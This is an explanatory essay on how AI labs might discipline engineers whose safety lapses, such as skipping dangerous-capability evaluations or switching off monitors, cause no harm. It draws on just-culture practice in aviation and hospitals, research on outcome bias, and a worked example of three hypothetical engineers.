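# How AI labs should treat engineers whose safety lapses cause no harm

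## Harmless lapses and the three ways to respond to them

A safety lapse is any departure from a required safety practice, whether the person forgot, misunderstood or deliberately ignored it. An engineer at an AI lab might skip a required test or switch off a monitor that should have stayed on. The lapse is harmless if no damage follows, which is often the case, for example because the model turns out to lack the dangerous ability the test was meant to detect, or because nobody tries to misuse it. Managers who learn of a harmless lapse have to decide what, if anything, to do about the person responsible.

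Hospitals and airlines have argued for decades over how to respond to harmless lapses, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Managers can punish people according to the harm that followed, punish nobody, or respond to what the person did and knew at the time, regardless of the outcome.

### What an engineer can skip or switch off

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Labs run evaluations before they train a model further, let their own staff use it or release it. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures abilities that could help someone do great damage. In one example from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, testers check how much useful information a model gives to someone building a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and whether the model can work the relevant tools,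 for instance by ordering materials online. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses such requests, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals and the test should come close to measuring the most help the attacker could get.

The results then pass up a chain of people, all of whom depend on somebody having run the tests. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, receives a report on the automated tests. It can ask for slower, more thorough testing, such as trials by human experts, and it recommends what protection the model needs. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal specialists assess the risks. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the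 policy, then judge whether the assessment is adequate.

A safeguard is a technical or procedural barrier against harm, such as a monitor, an access limit or a required sign-off. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that uses automated detectors to inspect a model's internal activity as the model produces each fragment of text. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the model use it covers.

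An engineer in a hurry therefore has something to gain by switching the monitor off. Other bypasses are just as ordinary, such as leaving untrusted code connected to the internet, dismissing an alert without looking into it, or signing for a check that a colleague never made. Evaluations can also go wrong without anybody skipping them. In an October 2024 review that is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk.

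Some of these checks apply before a lab's own staff start using a model, well before any public release. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this use internal deployment and warns that companies may give such models privileged work, including automating AI research. It found that rules for this stage appeared to be absent, but labs have since added some. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lets the company approve a model for internal use if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and requires it to write down why. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before wider internal use as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* singled out this review as an overlooked step.

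A skipped evaluation can leave a dangerous capability undetected. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model. Within a few days, the results and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's scheme, a model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. If OpenAI had skipped the tests, Astra would have been just as capable, and staff might have used it for weeks under the weaker rules without any accident.

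### Harmless lapses and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Near misses overlap with harmless lapses but are not the same, and two blood-bank cases show the difference. Both come from *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), a primer for hospital executives by David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who advised airlines and hospitals on human error.

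In one case, a technologist is fetching two units of a patient's own stored blood when a colleague interrupts her with a question, and she brings back donated blood instead. A second technologist sees a computer warning and stops the blood from going out. This is a near miss, and it is also a harmless lapse because the first technologist didn't do what her job required. In the other case, a technologist must have a second person check a unit before it leaves the blood bank. The only person available is a supervisor she dislikes, so she forges another colleague's initials and issues the unit unchecked. This is a serious lapse, though a harmless one, and it isn't a near miss because the unit was the right one and the check would have found no error. A near miss can also happen without a lapse, as when every engineer follows procedure but a model slips through a software flaw nobody knew about,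 and someone stops it in time.

The difference matters because a near miss tends to come to light by itself. A computer warning revealed that the blood was wrong, but the hospital learned of the forged initials only because the colleague happened to notice them.

Harmless lapses still deserve attention because they can create hazards. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident when it coincides with a particular set of worst-case conditions. A lab that deploys an untested model may have entered such a state. Whether damage follows depends on what the model can do, who uses it and what they ask of it, most of which the engineer does not control. A month without harm is therefore weak evidence that skipping the test was reasonable.

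### Punishing by outcome, punishing nobody, and just culture

Under outcome-based discipline, managers punish a lapse according to the harm that followed it. Marx describes a points scheme that Parkland Hospital in Dallas once used for medication errors. A nurse received up to 5 points for the type of error, up to 6 for the way of giving the drug and up to 6 for the class of drug. The outcome then added 5 points if the patient came to no harm and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed. The worst possible harmless error therefore scored 22, which earned a written warning, while the most trivial error scored 74 if the patient died, a gap that nothing the nurse did or knew could close. Marx accepts that outcomes should count when somebody intends harm, but he objects that a lucky drunk nurse could keep a job that a careful but unlucky nurse would lose.

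Under a blame-free policy, nobody is punished for a lapse, so nobody has a reason to hide one. Its appeal in medicine owed much to Lucian Leape, a Harvard professor who told the US Congress in the late 1990s that punishing people for mistakes was the greatest single obstacle to preventing them. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) also saw such punishment as an obstacle, but he thought a no-blame culture neither feasible nor desirable, since a small proportion of unsafe acts, such as sabotage or reckless rule-breaking, deserve punishment. He argued that a blanket amnesty would offend people's sense of justice and that the workforce would not find it credible. Marx knew of no organisation, including those that called themselves blame-free, that would spare a person from punishment for being reckless with other people's safety.

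Reason's alternative was a just culture. He described it as "an atmosphere of trust" in which an employer encourages and even rewards people for supplying safety information, while everyone knows the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In practice, employers don't punish honest error but still hold people to account for reckless or malicious conduct. This is a form of conduct-based discipline, in which managers respond to what the person did and knew, regardless of the outcome. Marx said in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview six years after his primer, that "reckless behavior is reckless behavior whether it caused harm or not."

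Just culture, as Marx taught it, sorts conduct into three categories. Human error is an unintended slip, omission or mistake. At-risk behaviour is a chosen shortcut whose risk the person did not see or thought was justified. Reckless behaviour is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Only reckless behaviour calls for punishment, while at-risk behaviour calls for coaching and changes to whatever made the shortcut attractive.

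Marx opposed punishing every knowing breach of a rule regardless of outcome, although this would be easier to administer than a system with a middle category. First, rules do not fit every situation, so breaking one is sometimes right. Second, knowing breaches are very common. At one US airline, more than half of maintenance mishaps involved one, and most of these breaches had become habits whose danger the workforce did not recognise. He argued that if managers punish all of them, employees will report that they followed the procedure, and the employer will never find out about the habit.

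### From aviation to hospitals

The practice is older than the term "just culture". Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a scheme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator has waived penalties for many inadvertent violations that they report. British Airways built a similar system in the 1990s. Reason studied both programmes to work out what makes people willing to report, and he argued that such reporting depends on a just culture. Aviation then adopted his version of the idea, and guidance hosted by SKYbrary, an online library of flight safety, repeats his rejection of "no-blame" almost verbatim.

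Reason (2000) presented the argument to doctors in the *British Medical Journal*, and Marx's primer followed a year later. The American Nurses Association credits that primer with the first use of the term "just culture", although Reason had used it in 1997. Reason drew his line with accidents and near misses in mind, but Marx came to insist that managers should treat the same choice in the same way even when no harm had come close. By 2007 he had also simplified his four overlapping labels from 2001 (human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation) into the three categories that hospitals know. Fairview Health Services, a hospital system in Minnesota, was among the early adopters. By its own account on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, it began work on its culture in 2001 and joined a statewide effort in 2003. The evidence on how well hospitals have done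 with the idea since then is mixed.

### Three engineers

Three hypothetical engineers work at the same AI lab, which requires a dangerous-capability evaluation before any new model goes into internal use. The engineer in charge of the model must record that the evaluation took place. Each of the three lets a model go into internal use without the evaluation.

Engineer A forgot to run the evaluation. Engineer B remembered but skipped it because a deadline was close and B's team often skips it when time is short. Engineer C also remembered, and knew that an earlier version of the model had done far better at hacking tasks than anyone expected. C skipped the evaluation despite this warning sign and recorded it as done. Colleagues used all three models, and no harm followed.

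On these bare facts, A's lapse looks like human error, B's like at-risk behaviour and C's like reckless behaviour. Real cases need tests to tell the three apart, and people dispute the results. A resembles the technologist in Marx's blood bank who forgot which blood she was fetching, and C resembles the one who forged the initials. B resembles a phlebotomist, who draws blood, who labelled her samples at the nurses' station instead of at the bedside so that an irritated patient could have the lights off again. She mislabelled a tube as a result, and the patient had a moderately severe transfusion reaction. Marx nonetheless expected most people to find her far less culpable than the forger, whose patient was fine.

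Managers who look only at outcomes can't make that distinction, because in each case they see, at most, a model in use and no damage. The engineers differ in what they knew and intended, which the outcome doesn't reveal. Outcome-based discipline therefore leaves all three unpunished, as a blame-free policy would. The two policies differ only once harm occurs, and then chance determines who is punished under outcome-based discipline. If A's model had been the dangerous one, the lab would have punished A for forgetting and left C alone. Just culture is the only one of the three policies under which A gets help, B gets coaching along with the rest of the team, and C faces discipline before any harm occurs.

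Checking the paperwork would not be enough either. An auditor reading the evaluation records would find entries missing for A and B and a complete one for C, and so would question A and B but clear C, the most culpable of the three. Computer logs could expose C's false entry, because they would show that no test ran. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI systems search them for, among other things, worrying behaviour by insiders. Logs would help less in establishing whether C had understood the warning sign or whether A had really forgotten.

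## Why blame follows harm, and what that does to safety

An AI lab can end up punishing by outcome even without a points scheme like Parkland's. Managers who intend to judge an engineer by what they did and knew may still judge more harshly when harm followed. Psychologists call this outcome bias and have measured it in students, doctors and experts in patient safety.

### The same decision with a different ending

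A bad outcome is sometimes fair evidence of a bad decision. A manager who knows only that a model caused damage can reasonably suspect that somebody ignored a warning. To demonstrate a bias, researchers must therefore tell the people judging a decision everything the decision-maker knew, so that the outcome gives no further evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey ran five experiments designed this way in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988).

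In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across all the matched pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of a case, with other cases in between. Many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

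The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description included, so another experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man who gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. In the last experiment, 111 students each saw only one outcome. They became less willing to let a classmate choose gambles for them after the classmate had lost on the turn of a card.

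Baron and Hershey asked eight people in the first group whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven had still shown the bias, giving higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

With only 20 students, the first experiment could not measure the size of the effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read a single version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a larger gap than in 1988. Unlike the students, few of these participants said they should disregard the outcome, and even the 44 who did rated the successful decision higher. A lab that wants to base discipline on conduct may therefore have to persuade its managers of that principle before addressing their failures to follow it.

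Professionals judging their own field do much the same. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which anaesthesia had gone wrong. The researchers also wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one, it rose by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

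Every patient in that study was injured, so it compares bad outcomes with worse ones. A Dutch experiment, *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), includes lapses that did no harm. It asked 62 supervisors to mark trainee doctors on six written cases. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering or testing for a blood clot in the lung. The omission is the same whether the patient recovers on antibiotics or gets worse because there was a clot. Supervisors gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the omission did no harm and 5.25 when it did. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average mark was a pass only when the omission did no harm.

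The supervisors' written comments would not have revealed the reason. About 97% of their points were about the trainee's reasoning, and hardly any were about what happened to the patient. Managers can likewise write a disciplinary report entirely about conduct even when the outcome determined how severe the discipline was.

Outcomes also affect whether anyone looks into a lapse. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people three hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation, and varied only the harm to the patient. Ratings of staff responsibility rose slightly, from 2.99 out of 5 after little or no harm to 3.25 after a death. Ratings of how important it was to investigate rose more, from 4.09 to 4.73. Of the 41 patient safety experts, 6 chose a punitive recommendation after little or no harm and 10 did after a death. That is a small sample,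 and experts assigned less responsibility to staff overall, but their training had not removed the bias. Lea and colleagues point out that the versions differed only by chance, so there was as much to learn from the harmless incident as from the fatal one.

### Hindsight bias

People often confuse outcome bias with hindsight bias, which is the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome looked beforehand once it is known. Suppose engineer B skipped the evaluation when a sensible estimate of the risk was 1 in 1,000, and harm followed. A manager with hindsight bias might think B should have seen a risk of 1 in 20. A manager with outcome bias accepts 1 in 1,000 and still thinks worse of B than if nothing had happened. Baron and Hershey kept hindsight bias out of their experiments by stating the odds, but nobody does that in a real inquiry, so the two biases can add up.

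*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) measured outcome bias and hindsight bias in 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. Each doctor read four cases, chosen to vary in quality of care. Each case had a good outcome, a bad outcome or no stated outcome, assigned at random. The doctors judged the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. Unlike the experiments above, this one had a group who did not know the outcome, so it can show which way knowing the outcome shifted judgments.

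| Case (quality of care) | Rated adequate: good / no / bad outcome | Estimated chance of a bad outcome: good / no / bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 88% / 84% / 44% | 20% / 15% / 32% |
| Trauma (below average) | 43% / 31% / 9% | 32% / 32% / 44% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 24% / 8% / 5% | 38% / 49% / 62% |

In the abdominal case, a bad outcome turned many doctors against care that they would otherwise have accepted. In the chest-pain case, the care was poor, and only 8% of doctors accepted it unless the patient did well, when 24% did. The good outcome seems to have made some doctors more lenient, just as people are more lenient with an engineer when a skipped evaluation turns out not to matter. The margins of error for the two figures overlap a little, so this effect is less certain than the harsher judgment in the abdominal case. In the fourth case, a headache with excellent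 care, the outcome made no significant difference to either judgment. Flawless work may therefore protect a person from the bias, but that doesn't help an engineer who has skipped a step.

### Near misses that look like successes

Nobody is harmed in a near miss, so people who judge by outcomes tend to count it as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, and only a failure lowered the ratings significantly.

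Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. The first group felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of how likely failure was.

It is reasonable to lower an estimate of risk somewhat after a harmless lapse, but a single lapse is very weak evidence that the risk is small. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that skipping a test leads to harm once in 100 times or once in 1,000. After one harmless skip, the probability they give the higher rate should fall from 50% to 49.8%. After 100 harmless skips, it should fall to about 29%. A long record therefore deserves some weight, but only if the cases are alike. Each new AI model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, so a team that has safely skipped the test on ten weak models has learned little about the risk of skipping it on a strong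 one.

People's response to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. Later work by the same group, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace-safety professionals, says people can see the same event as "resilient", meaning that good work prevented the accident, or as "vulnerable", meaning that luck did. It adds that most people find near misses reassuring.

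A skipped evaluation is even easier to misread, since there may be no frightening moment to look back on. People can recognize it as a lucky escape only if someone asks what would have happened if the model had been dangerous.

In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a study of incident reporting, a hospital nurse describes picking up the wrong intravenous fluid, noticing the mistake and putting it back. The nurse had heard that this counts as a near miss and should be reported, but thought that staff "would drown in paperwork" if they reported every one. Because no harm was done, it was easier to justify moving on. The nurse has a point about the paperwork, but if nobody reports these mistakes, the hospital can't find out that two fluids look too much alike.

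### Why punishing only harm fails to deter

Supporters of outcome-based discipline might reply that the fear of punishment will make engineers careful even if managers are biased. Simple arithmetic shows when that works. Suppose that skipping an evaluation saves an engineer 1 unit of effort, that harm follows once in 1,000 skips, and that the lab dismisses anyone whose skip causes harm. Dismissal costs the engineer 200 units. The expected penalty for one skip is then

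1/1,000 × 200 = 0.2 units.

By skipping, the engineer gains 1 unit and risks an average loss of 0.2, for an average net gain of 0.8 units. This remains true even if the accident would be a catastrophe for everyone else. If it would do 1,000,000 units of damage to the lab and the public, each skip does an average of 1,000 units of damage so that the engineer can gain 1.

In general, an engineer gains by skipping whenever the saving is greater than the probability of harm multiplied by the penalty. To deter an engineer in this example, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 units, five times the loss from dismissal. Beyond dismissal, an employer can do little more than withhold a bonus or sue, and an engineer has only so much to lose. If harm follows once in 10,000 skips, the necessary penalty rises to 10,000 units. If the lab can trace only half of all accidents to the skip that caused them,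 it doubles to 20,000. The rarer the harm, the more the necessary penalty exceeds what a lab can impose, and the worst accidents are likely to be among the rarest.

The scheme fails even for engineers who fear dismissal more than most. The figure of 200 already includes how much the engineer minds losing the job, and that fear would have to be five times as strong for the scheme to work.

Repeated skipping makes the problem worse. An engineer who plans to skip 100 evaluations saves up to 100 units and has a 9.5% chance of causing harm, for an expected penalty of about 19 units. Half of all engineers could skip nearly 700 evaluations each before anything went wrong. If 1,000 engineers skip one evaluation each, on average one is dismissed and nothing happens to the other 999. If Dillon and Tinsley are right, many of those 999 will then feel safer than before. An engineer who comes to treat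 the risk as 1 in 2,000 expects a penalty of only 0.1 units per skip.

A lab can deter skipped evaluations much more effectively by raising the chance of a response than by raising the penalty. Suppose it checks its computer logs at random and catches one skipped evaluation in 20. A penalty of just over 20 units, a tenth of the penalty of dismissal, is then enough to outweigh the saving from skipping, on average. This arithmetic doesn't apply to engineer A, who forgot the evaluation and so never weighed a penalty against a saving. Heavier penalties also give people more reason to hide their lapses instead of reporting them.

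### Moral luck

Blaming people for outcomes may be more than a mistake. Philosophers have debated it under the name "moral luck" since 1976, when Bernard Williams introduced the phrase and Thomas Nagel replied to him. Nagel imagined a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has only a little negligence to regret, although he has behaved in exactly the same way. Most people believe that nobody should be blamed for what they could not control, yet most also blame the driver more if he kills a child. Nagel thought that both convictions run deep and that no easy argument refutes either.

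Williams used the term "agent-regret" for the kind of regret that a driver feels, and a bystander does not, when the driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Other people will try to comfort him, but they would think something was wrong with him if he shrugged the death off. On this view, what people have done includes the results of their actions as well as their intentions, so if two engineers skip the same test and only one lapse leads to an injury, only that engineer has injured someone.

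This is a serious argument for treating the two engineers differently in some respects. The engineer whose lapse caused harm may owe the victim an apology, an explanation and help in putting things right. It is less clear that this engineer deserves heavier discipline. Heavier discipline makes sense if its purpose is to give people what they deserve and results are part of what they deserve, but not if an employer disciplines people to prevent the next accident, because both engineers are equally likely to skip the next test.

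Both sides can agree that Nagel's lucky driver was negligent even though he harmed no one. Moral luck may justify doing more in response when a lapse causes harm, but it doesn't justify ignoring the lapses of engineers B and C because their models turned out to be safe.

### When outcomes carry information

Economists have a more practical defence. An employer often can't see how carefully people work but can see the results, and so has to reward and punish people for results. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström showed that an additional signal is worth using if it provides information about the employee's action that the employer's other information does not. If *a* is the action, *x* is what the employer already observes and *y* is the outcome, then the outcome belongs in the contract only if the probability of *y* given *x* still depends on *a*.

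There is a similar idea in law. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that a bad outcome can be proper evidence in court. Its weight depends on how much more likely the outcome would be under one side's version of the facts than under the other's.

Suppose a lab keeps no records and knows only that engineers skip 10% of evaluations. Harm follows once in 1,000 skipped evaluations, as before, and once in 10,000 completed ones. If harm occurs, the probability that the engineer skipped the evaluation rises from 10% to about 53%, so the outcome is useful evidence but far from proof. If no harm occurs, the probability falls only to 9.99%.

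Now suppose that reliable logs record whether each evaluation ran. The manager then knows whether the engineer skipped one, and whether harm followed adds no information about that. By Holmström's test, the manager should ignore the outcome when judging whether the evaluation took place. The economic defence of outcome-based discipline is therefore weak for lapses that a lab can record, which include many skipped tests and disabled monitors.

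Harm can still be evidence of what the logs miss. The logs may confirm that an engineer ran an evaluation without showing whether the engineer tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. If the model later does something that a careful test would have caught, the lab has a reason to check the quality of the work. But the lab could find out more, and sooner, by having somebody repeat a sample of tests. Harm may also prompt an inquiry into what engineer C knew, but C's messages and notes are better evidence of that than the size of the accident.

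Luck can bias managers' judgments even when they have good information. *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) describes an experiment in which one person judged another's effort. The judges could observe the effort perfectly, as a manager with complete logs could, but luck still biased their judgments. This bias weakens the incentive to make an effort.

Brownback and Kuhn then tried two remedies, and neither worked. They first let either principals or agents control the information about luck. Principals did not avoid receiving it, and agents used it to reduce their own punishment. They also had independent third parties make the judgment. Logs can remove the best economic reason for judging by outcomes, but people will still do it out of habit.

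Outcome bias can also distort rewards. In *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, Loewenfeld (2025) designed an experiment in which agents choose between two lotteries on a principal's behalf. One lottery is clearly better overall, but the other pays more in most cases. Principals see the choice and both results before they decide whether to pay a bonus. Loewenfeld's model predicts that outcome bias can lead principals to reward agents for choosing the lottery the principals like less, because it usually pays more.

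Skipping an evaluation is this kind of choice, because it nearly always gets the model into use sooner and only rarely leads to disaster. A manager who gives a bonus for meeting the deadline may be rewarding the skip without knowing it. If the bonus is worth 2 units to the engineer, the engineer gains 3 units by skipping instead of 1, and the penalty needed to deter skipping rises from 1,000 units to 3,000.

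## How a lapse is classified

Managers who ignore the outcome of a lapse need another way to judge how serious it was. Airlines, railways and hospitals have written lists of questions, asked in a fixed order, in which each answer leads to another question or to a recommendation. Many are based on a list that James Reason published in 1997. The lists mostly classify honest slips the same way, and likewise risks taken knowingly, but they differ on deliberate shortcuts that the whole team takes.

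### Reason's culpability tree

Reason arranged his questions in a decision tree for grading how much a person is to blame for an unsafe act. An accident usually involves several unsafe acts, often by different people, and a manager applies the tree to each act separately.

The manager begins by asking whether the person meant to do what they did and, if so, whether they also meant the consequences. Someone who intended both has probably committed a crime, such as sabotage. Otherwise the manager asks whether the person had taken an unauthorised substance, and judges them less harshly if they took it for a medical condition. Reason's example is a co-pilot who had a tapeworm and was treating himself with drugs that made him drowsy. On the descent into Nairobi he misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. The Boeing 747 came out of cloud a little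 more than 200 feet above the ground, and the captain prevented a crash.

The manager next asks whether the person knowingly broke safe operating procedures. If so, the manager checks whether those procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. If they were, the person has committed a "possible reckless violation". If they were missing or unworkable, Reason called the violation system-induced and attributed the problem more to the organisation than to the person.

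For someone who did not knowingly break a rule, the manager applies the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The manager asks whether a colleague with comparable qualifications and experience would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, the error is blameless, although a person with a history of such errors may need training or a different job. If not, the manager looks for faults in the person's training or selection, or for inexperience. If there are none, the error may be negligent. The technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster would have failed the substitution test, but he was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason thought the system was mainly responsible for the error.

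Reason considered sabotage and the dangerous use of drink or drugs wholly unacceptable. Possible recklessness and possible negligence fell in a grey area where managers must use their judgment. He thought perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts were blameless.

He also assumed that the act had contributed to an accident or a serious incident that almost ended badly. To use the tree for harmless lapses, a lab would have to drop that assumption, but it could keep every question unchanged, because none of them concerns how much damage followed.

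### Console, coach or punish

David Marx's three categories lead more directly to a response. Managers console someone who made a human error, coach someone who chose an at-risk shortcut, and consider punishing someone who was reckless. *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, an article from the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, explains what each response involves.

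When someone makes a human error, the manager consoles them and changes the system to make the error harder to repeat. At an AI lab, that might mean software that blocks a model's release for internal use until an evaluation result is on file.

Coaching is a conversation in which the manager points out a risk that the person missed or underrated, and finds out why they took the shortcut. The manager then removes whatever made the shortcut attractive, such as praise for speed. ECRI distinguishes coaching from counselling, which is often the first formal step towards discipline. Reciting the policy doesn't count as coaching, since people who take shortcuts usually know the rule already but no longer notice the danger it guards against.

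Reckless behaviour can lead to anything from a reprimand to dismissal. A flowchart from UMMS, a US hospital system, adds a check for system failure to all three responses, including the one for recklessness.

### The NHS guide and the tool that replaced it

NHS England's *A just culture guide*, which draws on Reason's work, turned the questions into five tests for hospital managers. A manager uses the guide only when an investigation has begun to raise concerns about one person's actions, and applies the tests to each act separately, in this order.

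| Test | What the manager asks | Answer that ends the process | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm | Did the person intend any harm? | Yes | Management action, which could include suspension, discipline or referral to the police |
| Health | Are there signs of substance abuse, or of physical or mental illness? | Yes to any | Follow the policy on substance abuse or on health at work |
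| Foresight | Was there an agreed protocol or accepted practice? Was it workable and in routine use? Did the person knowingly depart from it? | No to any | Singling out the person is unlikely to be appropriate; look for wider causes |
| Substitution | Would comparable colleagues have done the same? Did the person miss training that colleagues received? Did senior staff fail to supervise? | Yes to any | Singling out the person is unlikely to be appropriate; look for wider causes |
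| Mitigating circumstances | Were there any significant ones? | Yes | Action against the person may not be appropriate; take senior advice |

A person whose answers never end the process faces management action, which ranges from training and closer supervision to suspension and disciplinary proceedings.

NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) has replaced the guide, according to the Social Partnership Forum's *Creating just and learning culture*. Managers may use the new tool only once an investigation of the wider system is under way, and a patient-safety specialist and a personnel specialist must apply it together.

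The tests also come in a new order, with substitution first, followed by foresight, deliberate harm, health and mitigating circumstances. If colleagues would have acted the same way, or if the protocol was unworkable or did not reflect accepted practice, the managers continue to investigate the system but stop asking about the individual unless they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. The deliberate-harm test now covers recklessness and wilful neglect as well as intent to harm, and after a "yes" a professional regulator or the police may become involved.

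### Engineers A, B and C

The older guide is better for classifying the three engineers' lapses because its questions separate what each engineer knew from what their colleagues did. Engineer A forgot the evaluation. Engineer B skipped it to meet a deadline, as B's team often does. Engineer C skipped it despite the earlier model's hacking results and recorded it as done.

Suppose the rule was in writing, there was time to run the evaluation, and all three had the usual training and supervision. Suppose too that A's and C's teams normally run the evaluation. None of the three intended harm, and none was ill or intoxicated, so the deliberate-harm and health tests do not distinguish between them.

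The foresight test decides Engineer A's case. The lab had a workable protocol in routine use, but A really forgot, and so did not knowingly depart from it. The manager should therefore look beyond A and ask why the lab relied only on one person's memory to keep an untested model away from its staff.

B's case ends at the same test for a different reason. B knowingly departed from the protocol, but B's team skips it so often that it is hardly in routine use. If B had been the only one to skip evaluations, the manager would have gone on to the substitution test, found that colleagues would have acted differently, and then had to decide whether the deadline was a significant mitigating circumstance. If it was an ordinary deadline, B would have faced management action.

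C's case reaches the end of the guide. C knew the protocol, which C's colleagues routinely follow, and deliberately departed from it. Comparable colleagues who had seen the earlier hacking results would not have skipped the test, and nothing mitigates the choice. The result is management action, which may include discipline. The false entry is a separate act that must be assessed separately under the guide, and the result is the same.

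Every answer would be the same if all three models had helped criminals break into a hospital's network. A would still have forgotten, B's team would still have been in the habit of skipping the test, and C would still have known about the warning sign.

The choice of procedure, by contrast, can change the result.

| Procedure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason's tree | Blameless error, if a colleague could easily have forgotten too | Possible reckless violation | Possible reckless violation |
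| Marx's categories | Human error: console | At-risk behaviour: coach | Reckless behaviour: consider punishment |
| *A just culture guide* | Singling out A unlikely to be appropriate | Singling out B unlikely to be appropriate | Management action, possibly discipline |
| *Being fair tool* | Depends on whether colleagues would have forgotten | Look at the system, unless B seems reckless | Action for suspected recklessness |

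Depending on the scheme, B is anything from possibly reckless to hardly worth singling out. Reason's tree groups B with C because both knowingly broke a workable rule, and it has no further question to separate them. Sam Cromie, in *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, reproduces a version for aircraft maintenance that tries to fix this with separate boxes for breaking a rule under pressure to get the job done and for ignoring a procedure that staff commonly ignore. Marx's answer suits B best. B chose to take a risk and will probably take it again, so somebody should talk to B, but B had no reason to think the choice was unusual or especially dangerous.

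Both NHS procedures also have gaps. If C had worked in B's team, a manager using the older guide would have excused the skipped test at the foresight stage, because that team did not routinely use the protocol, and would never have considered the warning sign. Only the false entry would have counted against C. The new tool closes that gap by letting managers continue whenever they suspect recklessness. However, it drops the question of whether the person knowingly departed from the protocol. If A forgot something that colleagues would have remembered, A could go through every stage without being excused and face management action, though this might only be extra training.

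### When everyone takes the shortcut

The substitution test excuses B because B's colleagues do the same thing. The test is meant to work this way, and the result is often fair, since another member of the team would not have got the evaluation done either. But the test compares people with their colleagues, so it can't detect a fault they all share.

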